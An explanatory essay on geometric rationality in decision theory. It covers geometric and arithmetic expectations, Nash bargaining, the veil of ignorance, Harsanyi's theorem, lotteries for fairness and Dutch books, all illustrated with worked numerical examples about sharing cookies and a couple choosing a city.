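# Choosing which uncertainties to average geometrically and which arithmetically

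## Two kinds of average and the boundary between them

Geometric rationality is an approach to decisions under uncertainty in which an agent averages some quantities arithmetically, by adding them, and others geometrically, by multiplying them. The mathematician Scott Garrabrant gave the name to a group of existing techniques in *Geometric Rationality* (2022), a series of essays on the discussion forum LessWrong. Nash bargaining, from economics, picks the agreement that maximizes the product of the parties' gains. Kelly betting sizes bets to maximize the expected logarithm of the bettor's wealth. Thompson sampling, a method for learning by trial, takes each action with the probability that it is the best one. Each of these techniques maximizes a geometric average, and Garrabrant writes that Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising probabilities on new evidence, arguably does too.

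The orthodox theory of rational choice uses only the arithmetic average. An agent who also uses the geometric average has to decide which uncertainties to average each way, and that decision can change what the agent does.

### The two expectations

Suppose a quantity x takes the values x₁, x₂, …, xₙ with probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ. The arithmetic expectation, written E, is the ordinary probability-weighted sum:

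E[x] = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + pₙxₙ

The geometric expectation, written G, multiplies where E adds, and each probability becomes an exponent:

G[x] = x₁^p₁ × x₂^p₂ × … × xₙ^pₙ

If a quantity is equally likely to be 1 or 9, E is (1 + 9)/2 = 5 and G is the square root of 1 × 9, which is 3. G never exceeds E, and they are equal only when every possible value is the same. This is the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means, or AM-GM.

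The arithmetic mean E responds to absolute changes in the values, while the geometric mean G responds to proportional changes. For the values 1 and 9, E is 5 and G is 3. Changing them to 2 and 8 leaves E at 5 but raises G to 4. Doubling the 1 and halving the 9 leaves G at 3 but lowers E to 3.25. An agent that maximizes G will therefore give up much of a high value to avoid a very low one.

There is another way to write G, which explains why logarithms turn up so often in this subject:

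G[x] = exp(E[ln x])

For 1 and 9, the logarithms are 0 and about 2.20, their mean is about 1.10, and the exponential of 1.10 is about 3. Because the exponential function always increases, the option with the highest expected logarithm also has the highest geometric expectation, G. Garrabrant prefers to speak of G because it has the same units as the quantity being averaged. The geometric expectation of a sum of money is in dollars, whereas it is hard to say what a "log dollar" is.

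The logarithm also shows why G needs non-negative values, since a negative number has no real logarithm. The product formula doesn't help either. With even odds of −4 and −9, the product is 36 and its square root is 6, so two losses would count as a gain. With even odds of −4 and 9, the product is −36, which has no real square root. Zero is allowed, but if it has any positive probability, G is zero however large the other values are.

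For this reason Garrabrant speaks of the geometric expectation of "natural features", things like dollars that cannot be negative. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality*, a December 2025 walk-through of the series, raises the objection that a stock of dollars can still shrink, so an agent that counts changes has to deal with negative numbers again.

### Nesting one average inside the other

Most decisions involve more than one uncertainty. Suppose an act's payoff may depend on a fair coin flip, and the agent gives equal probability to two hypotheses about the payoffs. Under hypothesis A, the act pays 1 on heads and 9 on tails. Under hypothesis B, it pays 4 either way. The table averages along the rows with E and down the columns with G.

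| | Heads | Tails | E over the coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis A | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Hypothesis B | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| G over the hypotheses | 2 | 6 | 4.47 or 4 |

The bottom right corner holds two numbers because the result depends on the order of averaging. Averaging over the coin first gives arithmetic means of 5 and 4 for the rows, and the geometric mean of those is √20, or 4.47. Averaging over the hypotheses first gives geometric means of 2 and 6 for the columns, and the arithmetic mean of those is 4. Using E for both uncertainties gives 18/4 = 4.5, and using G for both gives the fourth root of 144, or 3.46.

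Suppose the agent can take a sure 4.2 instead of the act. It refuses if it uses E throughout, or E over the coin inside G over the hypotheses. It accepts if it uses G over the hypotheses inside E over the coin, or G throughout. Its beliefs and payoffs are the same in all four cases.

The gap between 4.47 and 4 comes from the order of averaging. When the arithmetic average comes first, the 9 on tails makes up for the 1 on heads within hypothesis A, so the geometric average penalizes only the slight unevenness between 5 and 4. Taking the geometric average first penalizes the unevenness within each column, before the 9 can offset the 1. In general, E inside G is never lower than G inside E over the same table.

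An agent that uses only one kind of average doesn't have this problem. It can add up its four cells in any order and get the same result, whether it counts a given piece of randomness as part of the coin or part of the hypotheses. If it mixes the two kinds of average, that choice can change the result.

### Utility functions and the axioms behind them

The payoffs in decision theory are usually utilities. It matters for G that a utility function, the set of numbers that represents preferences over uncertain outcomes, has meaning only up to a shift and a positive rescaling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates this with holidays. You prefer Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. To find out by how much, you can imagine a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam and adjust the chance of Cardiff until you like the lottery exactly as much as Bangkok.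 If that happens at three quarters, Bangkok is three quarters of the way up the scale, so the utilities could be 0 for Amsterdam, 0.75 for Bangkok and 1 for Cardiff. They could equally be 1, 4 and 5, because the lottery fixes the relative distances but leaves the zero and the size of the unit open.

This freedom affects E and G in opposite ways when they combine several parties' utility functions. Under E, adding 10 to one party's utilities changes no choice, because every option's total rises by the same amount, but multiplying them by 10 gives that party ten times the weight. Under G, multiplying scales every option's score by the same factor and so changes no choice, but adding a constant can. Suppose one option is worth 1 to one party and 9 to the other, and a second option is worth 3.5 to each. The even option scores higher under G, by 3.5 to 3. If we add 10 to everyone's utilities,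 the uneven option scores higher, by about 14.5 to 13.5. An agent that averages geometrically across utility functions therefore doesn't need a common unit, but it does need a zero for each party. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* treats the zero as more troublesome than the unit.

The usual justification for maximizing E is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. It concerns an agent with preferences over lotteries, where a lottery yields each of several outcomes with a stated probability, and it rests on four axioms:

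- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent finds at least one to be as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, then for any third lottery C and any probability p, getting B with probability p and C otherwise is at least as good as getting A with probability p and C otherwise.

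An agent satisfies all four axioms if and only if some utility function exists whose arithmetic expectation it maximizes. Under independence, a part that two options share should not affect the choice between them. People violate this axiom even though it sounds close to undeniable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version of the economist Maurice Allais's example, in which someone draws one of a hundred tickets. Many people prefer a sure $2,400 to a gamble in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. If those 66 tickets become worthless in both options, many of the same people switch and take 33 tickets at $2,500 over 34 tickets at $2,400. The switch violates independence because both options changed in the same way. Whether this counts against the people or the axiom is still in dispute.

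### Geometrically rational preferences

Garrabrant sides against the axiom. His formal definition, which he offered as a working one and did not think good enough for every purpose, starts from a probability distribution over several utility functions, each with values in a fixed interval such as 0 to 1. For finitely many utility functions U₁, …, Uₙ with weights p₁, …, pₙ, the score of a lottery L is

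V(L) = E_L[U₁]^p₁ × E_L[U₂]^p₂ × … × E_L[Uₙ]^pₙ

where E_L[U] is the ordinary expected utility of L according to U. A preference ordering is geometrically rational if some such distribution exists for which the agent likes M at least as much as L exactly when V(M) is at least V(L). The agent averages arithmetically over what will happen, once for each utility function, and then geometrically over the utility functions. If the distribution puts all its weight on a single utility function, the outer average has nothing to do and the definition collapses into von Neumann and Morgenstern's.

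With two utility functions, the agent can strictly prefer a lottery to each of its possible outcomes, which violates independence. Suppose outcome A scores 0.9 on one function and 0.1 on the other, and outcome B scores the reverse. Each has V = √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3. A fair coin toss between them has an expected score of 0.5 on both functions, so V = 0.5, and the agent prefers the toss to either outcome. A von Neumann–Morgenstern agent never has this preference, because a lottery's expected utility is an average of its outcomes' utilities and cannot exceed the largest of them.

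The departure from expected-utility theory comes from nesting arithmetic averages inside a geometric one, not from the logarithm alone. An agent that maximizes only the geometric expectation of its wealth is an ordinary expected-utility maximizer whose utility is the logarithm of wealth, at least when ruin is impossible. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* suggests that taking logs would likewise turn a geometrically rational agent into an expected-utility maximizer. This works when every average is geometric, but Garrabrant's definition takes the logarithm of expected utilities rather than of individual outcomes, so the result is not the expectation of any function of outcomes.

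Garrabrant calls the line between the two kinds of averaging the AM-GM boundary. The boundary encloses clusters, or units, and the agent averages arithmetically within each unit and geometrically across units. In Nash bargaining the units are people. Each person's expected utility is an arithmetic average over their uncertainty about outcomes, and these expected utilities are multiplied together. In the table above, the units were the two hypotheses.

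He reads G as a demand for something like fairness between units and E as permission to ignore fairness within them, so that the parts of a unit may, in his terms, "exploit" each other. Suppose two parts each have 4, and a change would leave one with 0 and the other with 9. The change raises the arithmetic average from 4 to 4.5 but lowers the geometric average from 4 to 0. Accepting it may seem quite reasonable if the two parts are what one person gets on heads and on tails, but much less so if they are two people.

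If the units are too large, one member can dominate the others, as with the utility monster, an imaginary being that gets so much out of every resource that an agent maximizing total utility would give it everything. If they are too small, Garrabrant warns, the agent may take actions in proportion to their utilities and never really maximize. In 2022 he thought the right place for the boundary depended on context, though others have since proposed rules for finding it.

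### Updating and policies

An agent's uncertainties seldom resolve all at once, so we also need to distinguish updateful agents from updateless ones. An updateful agent revises its probabilities when it observes something, then picks the act that looks best by the revised ones. An updateless agent uses its prior probabilities to choose a policy, which assigns an action to every possible observation, and follows it whatever it sees. Wei Dai devised the best-known updateless theory, and LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* illustrates the difference with a woman who threatens to hunt down and beat anyone who steals from her. Once a theft has happened, carrying out the threat only harms her, so an updateful agent wouldn't do it. An updateless agent might, because a policy of following through may be worth the rare harm if it deters most thieves. The drawback, according to LessWrong's *Open-Minded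 Updatelessness*, is that an updateless agent in some senses does not learn.

The position of the boundary affects whether updateful and updateless agents choose differently. Suppose an agent that sees heads can change the heads payoffs in the table from 1 and 4 to 0.5 and 6. The coin is fair on both hypotheses, so seeing heads leaves them equally likely. An updateful agent that averages geometrically over hypotheses compares 2 with √3, or 1.73, and declines. An updateless agent with E over the coin inside G over the hypotheses evaluates whole policies. It gets 4.47 without the change and √(4.75 × 5), or 4.87, with it, so it accepts. Because the tails payoff under hypothesis A is high, the change lowers the average over the coin under A only from 5 to 4.75, while the average under B rises from 4 to 5.

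The other three arrangements produce no such conflict. With E throughout, both agents accept. With G throughout, or with E over the coin on the outside, both decline. In these arrangements the tails payoffs contribute a fixed amount or a fixed factor, which cancels out of the comparison. With E over the coin on the inside, the tails payoffs don't cancel, so a branch that did not happen still affects the choice. Abram Demski's *Geometric UDT* (November 2025) builds on this kind of structure. It splits the prior, the agent's beliefs before any observation, into hypotheses and selects the policy that maximizes the product of the hypotheses' gains over what they would get from updateful choice.

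An agent can be unsure of a coin flip, a hypothesis, a person's identity or a moral theory, and the formulas allow each uncertainty to be averaged either geometrically or arithmetically. Which average should be used for each, and why?

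## Two people sharing a resource

The best-known defence of the geometric average involves people sharing a resource. Suppose you are dividing ten cookies between Maya and Tom and want to satisfy both. Maya gets 1 unit of utility from each cookie she eats, and Tom gets 1,000 from each of his. One way to be impartial is to choose as if you were equally likely to be either person, which means averaging over who you are.

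| Maya's cookies | Tom's cookies | Maya's utility | Tom's utility | E over people | G over people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 0 |
| 3 | 7 | 3 | 7,000 | 3,501.5 | 144.9 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5,000 | 2,502.5 | 158.1 |
| 7 | 3 | 7 | 3,000 | 1,503.5 | 144.9 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Under E, every cookie that goes to Tom instead of Maya adds 999 to the total, so he gets all ten. Under G they get five each.

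### Why the scale drops out

If Maya gets x cookies, the geometric score is √(x × 1,000 × (10 − x)), which equals √1,000 × √(x(10 − x)). The first factor is about 31.6 for every split, so the best split is the one that maximizes x(10 − x), which is x = 5. Changing Tom's utility per cookie to 1 or 1,000,000 would change only the first factor, so the best split would still be x = 5.

This is useful because a utility function has no fixed unit, so Tom's 1,000 may only mean that he is counting in smaller units than Maya. Moulin's *Cardinal Welfarism*, a textbook chapter on comparing distributions of utility, contrasts the amount of a vitamin someone needs, which can be measured for everyone, with a taste for a certain piece of cake, which has no common scale. When the scale is private, people may also gain by misreporting it. Tom gains by overstating how much he likes cookies under a rule that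 adds utilities, and by understating it under a rule that raises whoever has least. Neither helps him under a rule that multiplies utilities.

Moulin also reports that, among formulas that combine people's utilities into one score, treat everyone alike and go up whenever anyone gains, only the product always gives the same ranking when one person's scale changes, and only the sum does when one person's zero changes. An agent that uses such a formula therefore can't have both kinds of independence.

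Sometimes the scale is informative. If the ten items were doses of a painkiller, and you had good evidence that each dose relieved a thousand times as much pain in Tom as in Maya, giving them five each would look like a mistake. The case for the product is strongest without such evidence.

### Weights

Now suppose you think you are twice as likely to be Maya as Tom. The score becomes x^(2/3) × (10 − x)^(1/3), leaving out Tom's constant factor. Taking logarithms gives

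(2/3) ln x + (1/3) ln(10 − x)

Giving Maya slightly more raises the first term at the rate (2/3)/x and lowers the second at the rate (1/3)/(10 − x). The best split makes these rates equal, so Maya gets twice as much as Tom, or about 6.67 cookies to his 3.33. In general, when utility is proportional to the amount received, each person's share of the resource equals their weight.

Weights don't work this way under E, because they only multiply the scale. Maya's 2/3 × 1 is still far below Tom's 1/3 × 1,000, so Tom still gets everything. If her weight is more than a thousand times his, she gets everything, and if it is exactly a thousand times his, all the splits tie. No choice of weights makes an agent that uses E prefer a compromise. The economist John Harsanyi proved that a group has to use a weighted sum of this kind if it obeys the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and respects unanimous preferences.

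Moulin gives an example in which the weights are the numbers of people with each preference. People in a shared workspace each like exactly one of five radio stations. A manager who maximizes the sum of utilities plays the most popular station all day. A manager who maximizes the utility of the worst-off person plays each station for a fifth of the time, however few fans it has. A manager who maximizes the product of utilities gives each station a share of the time equal to its share of the fans. Moulin finds this compromise appealing for tastes in music, but not for every resource. If five boats are sinking and a rescuer can reach only one, he thinks the rescuer should go to the fullest boat.

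When you count heads, you also have to decide what counts as a unit. If Maya has a sister with the same taste for cookies and you count three people, the sisters get two thirds of the cookies between them. If you count two households, they get half, and an agent that averages arithmetically inside a household is indifferent to whether one sister eats all five.

### The argument from the veil of ignorance

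The philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance is a thought experiment in which you choose without knowing who you are. *Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism* (Garrabrant, 2022) uses it to argue for multiplying. Behind the veil, a utilitarian maximizes the average of everyone's expected utility. An egalitarian, as Garrabrant defines one, maximizes the expected utility of whoever does worst. Both average arithmetically over what might happen to each person, and they disagree only about how to combine the expected utilities of different people.

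To apply these views you need up to three inputs:

1. the probability of being each person;
2. the zero point of each person's utility function;
3. the scale of each person's utility function.

The utilitarian needs the probabilities and the scales, while the egalitarian needs the zero points and the scales but not the probabilities, because the worst-off person counts no matter how unlikely you are to be that person.

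Since both views depend on the scales, each has its own utility monster. Garrabrant takes his examples from *Sesame Street*. The utilitarian's monster is Cookie Monster, who gets enormous utility from every cookie. The egalitarian's is Oscar the Grouch, who hates everything, so even the best possible world gives him barely more than zero utility. The egalitarian therefore spends almost all resources on improving Oscar's life very slightly. With the ten cookies, a utilitarian who takes the numbers at face value gives Tom all ten. An egalitarian gives Maya about 9.99, because she needs that many to get as much utility as Tom gets from the remaining crumb.

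Garrabrant thinks there is some hope of finding the first two inputs. The probabilities seem to him partly an empirical matter, like how likely you were beforehand to find yourself as each of these people. The zero points might come from a default world that everyone could accept as a baseline. He has no independent source for the scales, and both views depend on them.

His main result is that, given the other two inputs, some choice of scales always makes the two views recommend the same option, the Nash bargaining solution. He assumes that the agent can randomize and that some option gives everyone positive utility. The proof begins with the option A that has the highest geometric average of expected utilities. Everyone's expected utility under A must be positive, since a single zero would make the average zero. Rescaling doesn't affect which option has the highest geometric average, so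 we can choose scales that make everyone's expected utility under A equal to 1.

On these scales no option can have an arithmetic average above 1. Suppose option B gives one person 3 and the other 0, for an average of 1.5. B's geometric average is zero, but the agent could follow B with probability 0.1 and A otherwise. That gives the two people 1.2 and 0.9, whose geometric average is √1.08, or about 1.04. This is higher than A's, which contradicts the assumption that A has the highest geometric average. The same argument rules out any B with an arithmetic average above 1. For numbers close to 1, the logarithm rises at the same rate as the number itself, so a small enough move towards B raises both averages. The utilitarian therefore can't improve on A.

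The egalitarian can't either, because an option that raised the lowest utility above 1 would give everyone more than 1, and the average would then be above 1 too.

With the cookies, the right scales make each cookie worth 1/5 to both Maya and Tom, so that five cookies are worth 1. The egalitarian then wants five each. The utilitarian permits the even split but doesn't require it, since every split has an average of 1. The proof finds A first and then chooses the scales to fit. This helps someone who has no view about the scales, but it gives a utilitarian who is confident that Tom's 1,000 is real no reason to change it. Commenters on the essay objected that philosophers usually take utilitarianism to be about welfare, not the satisfaction of preferences, and Garrabrant agreed that he had meant preferences. He adds that even someone able to compare utilities between people might prefer the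 Nash solution because it is fairer.

A related idea appeared earlier in game theory. Shapley (1967), in *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games*, proposed accepting an outcome as a game's value only if some scaling of the players' utilities makes the outcome both equitable and efficient.

Garrabrant originally made the stronger claim that the option was more or less unique. A commenter, Caspar Oesterheld, pointed out that the proof shows the Nash solution has this property but not that other options lack it. Garrabrant corrected the essay and supplied a counterexample with three people. Person A can have any utility up to 1, while B's and C's utilities must satisfy b² + c² ≤ 1. The Nash solution gives A 1 and the other two about 0.71 each. Another option gives A 1, B 0.6 and C 0.8. If A's utilities are multiplied by 0.1, B's by 0.6 and C's by 0.8, the three end up with 0.1, 0.36 and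 0.64. No option has a higher total on these scales. A is the worst off and can't get more than 0.1, so no option has a higher minimum either. This option is therefore acceptable on both views, though it isn't the Nash solution.

Uniqueness returns if egalitarianism also requires that everyone has equal utility. We can then set that equal level to 1, and because the logarithm curves downwards, no option with an arithmetic average of at most 1 can have a geometric average above 1. Garrabrant says the problem can't arise with two people. He left open what happens with an egalitarian who maximizes the lowest utility, then the next lowest, and so on.

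### Nash's axioms

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, reached the product without a veil. He asked what two highly rational people with equal bargaining skill should expect from an agreement. His starting point is the disagreement point, the situation in which they don't cooperate, and he gives it utility zero for both. The scales remain arbitrary, and the solution mustn't depend on them. This requirement is called scale invariance. He then assumes three more things:

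- There is no other available agreement that both people would prefer.
- If the set of available utilities is symmetric between the two, they get equal utility.
- If the solution to a large set of options is still available in a smaller set, it is the solution to the smaller set too. Economists call this the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

For the cookies, the first two of these and scale invariance are enough. Dividing Tom's utilities by 1,000 makes the problem symmetric, so he and Maya get the same number of cookies, and since none are wasted, each gets five. The third assumption extends the result to less regular cases. Nash rescales the utilities so that the option with the highest product is at (1, 1), then shows that no available option has a sum above 2, as in Garrabrant's proof. He encloses the options in a larger symmetric set whose solution must be (1, 1). Since (1, 1)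 was available in the original set, it is the solution there too.

Other reasonable-looking assumptions give different solutions. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proved that a different set of four axioms also picks out a unique solution, which gives both people the same fraction of the most they could hope to gain. Nalebuff (2019), in *A Perspective-Invariant Approach to Nash Bargaining*, has an example where this solution differs from Nash's. Abe and Bea are sharing one serving of broccoli. Bea wants all of it, but Abe is full after two thirds. The Nash solution is half each, which gives Abe 75% of what he wants and Bea 50%. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives Bea 60% of the broccoli and Abe 40%, so each gets 60% of what they want. Nalebuff then applies Nash's axioms to what each person gives up relative to their ideal, instead of what they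 gain, and Bea gets two thirds.

Experiments don't settle which of these perspectives people take. Nalebuff cites two in which players divided tokens that were worth more to one player than to the other. In Nydegger and Owen's experiment, the agreements were closer to equal sacrifices than to equal gains. In Roth and Malouf's, eight of nine agreements were at or near equal gains. The players in the second experiment, at least, were not ignoring the scale, though tokens with a cash value are easier to compare than how much two people like cookies.

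### Where the zero comes from

The product still depends on the zeros, which are set by what each person gets if there is no deal. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* notes that the plain product of utilities is the special case in which both disagreement values are zero. Suppose four of the ten cookies already belong to Tom, who keeps them if there is no deal. The product of the gains is now largest when Maya gets three cookies and Tom seven. Or suppose Tom owns none, but if they reach no deal, Maya can destroy something of his that he values as much as four cookies. Tom's disagreement value is then minus four cookies, and the product is largest when Maya gets seven and Tom three.

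Nash avoided this second problem in 1950 by considering only cases where neither person can affect the other without consent. The disagreement point is then whatever each would have alone. It is harder to say what the disagreement point is in Garrabrant's version, because an agent behind a veil of ignorance has no negotiations that could fail. Garrabrant suggests using a default world but doesn't say how to find it.

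Maximizing the product can lead to an absurd choice if the zero point is badly chosen. If each person's zero is their ideal of having all ten cookies, an even split is a loss of 5 for Maya and 5,000 for Tom, and the product of the losses is 25,000. Throwing every cookie away gives losses of 10 and 10,000, whose product is 100,000, so maximizing the product would mean throwing the cookies away. Nalebuff makes the same observation about his broccoli example, where the product of the sacrifices is largest when there is no agreement. Nash's rule avoids this problem because it compares only options in which neither person falls below the disagreement point. That works for bargainers, who can always walk away, but not for an agent who must choose between options that each leave someone below zero.

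Such an agent could move the zeros down until every utility is positive, but there is more than one way to do this. Moulin illustrates the difficulty with the location of a public facility on a straight road, where each resident's utility falls with distance. Suppose the road is one mile long, and one resident lives at the west end and another 0.6 miles along it. If the zero for both is having the facility a mile away, maximizing the product puts it 0.3 miles along, halfway between them. If each person's zero is the farthest the facility could actually be from their home, the first resident's zero stays at a mile but the second's becomes 0.6 miles. The facility then goes 0.5 miles along, much nearer the second resident. Raising your own zero always helps you under this rule, so Tom gains by exaggerating how well he would do without a deal, though he gains nothing by exaggerating how much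 he likes cookies.

### Side payments

Now suppose Maya and Tom can also pay each other, and let the numbers be dollars, so that Maya would pay up to $1 for a cookie and Tom up to $1,000. With five cookies each, Maya has $5 worth and Tom has $5,000 worth. If Tom instead took all ten and gave Maya $4,000, he would be left with $6,000 worth and both would be better off. The even split is therefore wasteful when people can pay each other. One could object to the product on these grounds, arguing that the cookies should go to whoever values them most, as they do under E, and that the two can then divide the money fairly.

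Maximizing the sum gives the cookies to the right owner but doesn't determine how to divide the money, because the total is $10,000 whatever Tom pays Maya. Maximizing the product determines both. If Tom takes all the cookies and pays Maya t dollars, the product is t × (10,000 − t), which is largest when each gets $5,000. Nash's paper ends with this case and finds that, when both people's utility is roughly linear in money, the solution uses the deal with the largest total and gives both the same money profit. Side payments therefore add options and supply a common unit, but a fair split still requires either the product or a separate rule for dividing the surplus.

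The payments also have to be real. If Tom takes the cookies and pays nothing, Maya is back where she was under E. Tom may not have $5,000, and Maya may offer only $1 a cookie because she is poor. Nalebuff describes a negotiation in which a partner about 2,000 times the size of his company could save $5 million by working with it. The partner asked for 80%, arguing that it needed more dollars to get the same benefit. Nalebuff's side replied that if money mattered so little to the partner, it could easily give up 80%. Both arguments compare what a dollar is worth to each side. If utility is linear in money for both, the Nash solution gives each $2.5 million regardless of that comparison.

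## A couple deciding where to live

Maya and Tom knew what every split of the cookies would give them, but people who share a decision may also be unsure what will happen. They then have to average over both events and people, and the order can change the decision. Garrabrant's example is a married couple, Alice and Bob, who are choosing a city in which to buy a house and spend the rest of their lives. He treats the couple as one agent with preferences of its own.

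Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob's preference is strong enough that they would move to Boston if these were the only options. But Bob may get a job offer in California. He would like living there much better than in either city, and Alice would like it about as much as Boston. They think there is an 80 percent chance that the offer will come next week, and if it does, they will go. If it doesn't, Garrabrant has them choose Atlanta, because Bob already does very well in the worlds where they live in California.

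The couple therefore prefer Boston to Atlanta, but they prefer "California if possible, otherwise Atlanta" to "California if possible, otherwise Boston". This violates the independence axiom, since the two plans combine each city with the same chance of California.

Garrabrant gives no utilities for the example, so the ones below are illustrative. Each person's utility is zero if they reach no agreement, as in Nash bargaining, and the two people have equal weight.

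| | Atlanta | Boston | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| Alice | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Product | 6 | 16 | 40 |

Without California, Boston has the higher product, 16 to Atlanta's 6. The geometric mean is the square root of the product, so it gives the same ranking.

### Chance first or people first

Suppose the couple average over chance first. If the fallback is Atlanta, Bob's expected utility is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 = 8.2 and Alice's is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 6 = 4.4. Finally, they multiply the two expected utilities.

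If they average over people first, they take the geometric mean of their two utilities for each city, which is 6.32 for California, 4 for Boston and 2.45 for Atlanta. They then take the ordinary expectation of these numbers.

| Policy | Bob's expected utility | Alice's expected utility | Chance first: product of the two | People first: expected geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, else Atlanta | 8.2 | 4.4 | 36.08 | 5.55 |
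| California, else Boston | 8.8 | 4 | 35.2 | 5.86 |

Atlanta is the better fallback if chance goes inside and people outside. Boston is better if people go inside and chance outside.

Economists call these two orders ex ante and ex post. In Mongin and Pivato (2018), the ex ante criterion respects people's unanimous preferences before the uncertainty resolves. The ex post criterion respects them afterwards and adds a principle for how society should deal with uncertainty. They explain that a society can satisfy both criteria under risk, where the probabilities are given, but not under uncertainty in general. Alice and Bob agree on the 80 percent, so theirs is the easier case, but the two orders still give different results once the couple multiply.

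### Why the offer changes the fallback

Write b for Bob's utility in the fallback city and a for Alice's. If the couple average over people first, a policy scores

0.8 × √(10 × 4) + 0.2 × √(b × a)

The fallback appears only in the second term, so the couple can ignore California and choose the fallback that maximizes √(b × a). They choose Boston whatever the chance of an offer. In any sum over worlds, what you do in one world affects only that world's term, so you can maximize the sum one world at a time.

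If the couple average over chance first, the score is a product of sums:

(0.8 × 10 + 0.2b) × (0.8 × 4 + 0.2a) = 25.6 + 1.6a + 0.64b + 0.04ab

The terms 0.64b and 0.04ab are higher for Boston, by 1.92 and 0.4, but 1.6a is higher for Atlanta by 3.2, which is more than the other two differences combined. That term comes from multiplying Bob's utility in California by Alice's utility in the fallback city, so it combines two worlds that can't both happen. Because of terms like this, you can't find the best act in one world without knowing what happens in the others. Garrabrant calls such a preference non-local.

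The same point holds in percentage terms. With Boston as the fallback, Bob expects 8.8 and Alice expects 4. Changing the fallback to Atlanta lowers Bob's expectation by 0.6, or about 7 percent, and raises Alice's by 0.4, or 10 percent. Without California, the same change would lower Bob's by 75 percent and raise Alice's by 50 percent.

One objection is that Bob could promise to compensate Alice if they end up in Boston, which might leave both of them better off, as with the cookies. Garrabrant accepts this where compensation is possible, but he deliberately chose a decision too big for it to be practical.

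### A prize that only one person can have

The order of averaging also determines whether a lottery can be fairer than any of its outcomes. Diamond (1967) raised this issue in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, a comment on a paper by Harsanyi. Suppose two patients have an equal claim to one kidney. The patient who gets it will have a utility of 9 and the other will have 1. You can give it to one of them outright or toss a fair coin.

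| Order of averaging | Give it to one patient outright | Toss a coin |
|---|---|---|
| E throughout | 5 | 5 |
| G over patients, then E over the toss | 3 | 3 |
| E over the toss, then G over patients | 3 | 5 |

Many people think the toss is better because it gives both patients a chance. Only the order of averaging in the last row scores the toss higher. If you average over patients first, the score is 3 whoever gets the kidney, so averaging over the toss still gives 3.

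*Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) restates Diamond's complaint that a utilitarian who weights two people equally is indifferent to holding a lottery between them, while basic fairness favours the lottery. It proposes a planner who chooses at random, as Diamond wanted. *Social preferences and expected utility* (2023) cites Fudenberg and Levine's 2012 result that a single fair coin is enough to make this kind of fairness conflict with even a weak form of independence.

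The last row has an awkward consequence. Suppose the coin has landed and the first patient has won. Giving her the kidney now scores 3, and tossing again would score 5. A planner who starts afresh after each toss would keep tossing and never hand over the kidney. To stop after one toss, the planner has to keep counting the loser's earlier chance of winning.

In Wei Dai's version, one AI wants paperclips and another wants staples. Each gets a utility of 1 if at least 60 percent of the accessible universe becomes its favourite item, and 0 otherwise. At most one can succeed, and a destructive war could leave both with 0. If they built a joint successor to maximize a weighted sum of their utilities, it would pursue whichever goal scored higher, even by a tiny margin, so the AI that expected to lose would refuse to merge. Both might accept a successor that gave each goal about an even chance,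 but an expected-utility maximizer can't strictly prefer that lottery to both of its outcomes. One reply is that the AIs could toss a coin first and then build a successor to maximize the winner's utility. The successor would be an ordinary expected-utility maximizer, and the fairness would come from the agreement to toss the coin.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The paper that Diamond was answering contains the best-known argument against multiplying. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, assumed three things:

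- Each person maximizes expected utility.
- The group also maximizes expected utility.
- The group respects unanimity. If everyone prefers one lottery to another, so does the group, and if everyone is indifferent, so is the group. This is the Pareto principle.

It follows that the group's utility function is a weighted sum of its members' utility functions. *Measure of Morality* (2025) states this result formally, with the second assumption made explicit.

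By the Pareto principle, the couple's score for a policy can depend only on Bob's expected utility and Alice's. If the couple follow one policy with probability p and another otherwise, each person's expected utility is a weighted average of its values under the two policies. Because the couple maximize expected utility, their score must be the same weighted average of the two policies' scores. The score must therefore be a weighted sum of Bob's and Alice's expected utilities, possibly with a constant added.

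With a weighted sum, the couple can't make the choices Garrabrant describes. If they move from Boston to Atlanta, Bob loses 3 and Alice gains 2, so Atlanta is better exactly when Alice's weight is more than 1.5 times Bob's, with or without California. With equal weights, Boston scores higher both times, 8 to 7 as a city and 12.8 to 12.6 as a fallback.

Alice and Bob each maximize expected utility. The product of their expected utilities also respects unanimity, since it rises whenever both expect more utility. The couple therefore reject only the second assumption, that the group must maximize expected utility.

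*Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023) recounts an exchange about this assumption. Diamond and the economist Amartya Sen had criticized Harsanyi for applying independence to ethical preferences. Harsanyi replied in 1975 that when we act for other people we should follow, "if anything, higher standards of rationality" than in our private affairs. Sen answered that he did not think a higher standard of rationality meant following the independence axiom. The paper is closer to Sen's view, on the grounds that Harsanyi's assumption prevents a society from being more averse to risk than its members are.

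Harsanyi's reply works only if rationality requires independence. The usual argument for this is that someone could exploit an agent that violates independence.

### Dutch books and money pumps

A Dutch book is a set of deals that an agent accepts willingly but that leaves it worse off for certain. In a simple example from Garrabrant, you offer Alice and Bob a choice between the two policies, and they choose Atlanta as the fallback. The job offer doesn't come. You now offer them Boston instead of Atlanta for a penny. If they go by the first table, in which Boston wins by 16 to 6, they pay. They end up in Boston a penny poorer than if they had picked it as the fallback.

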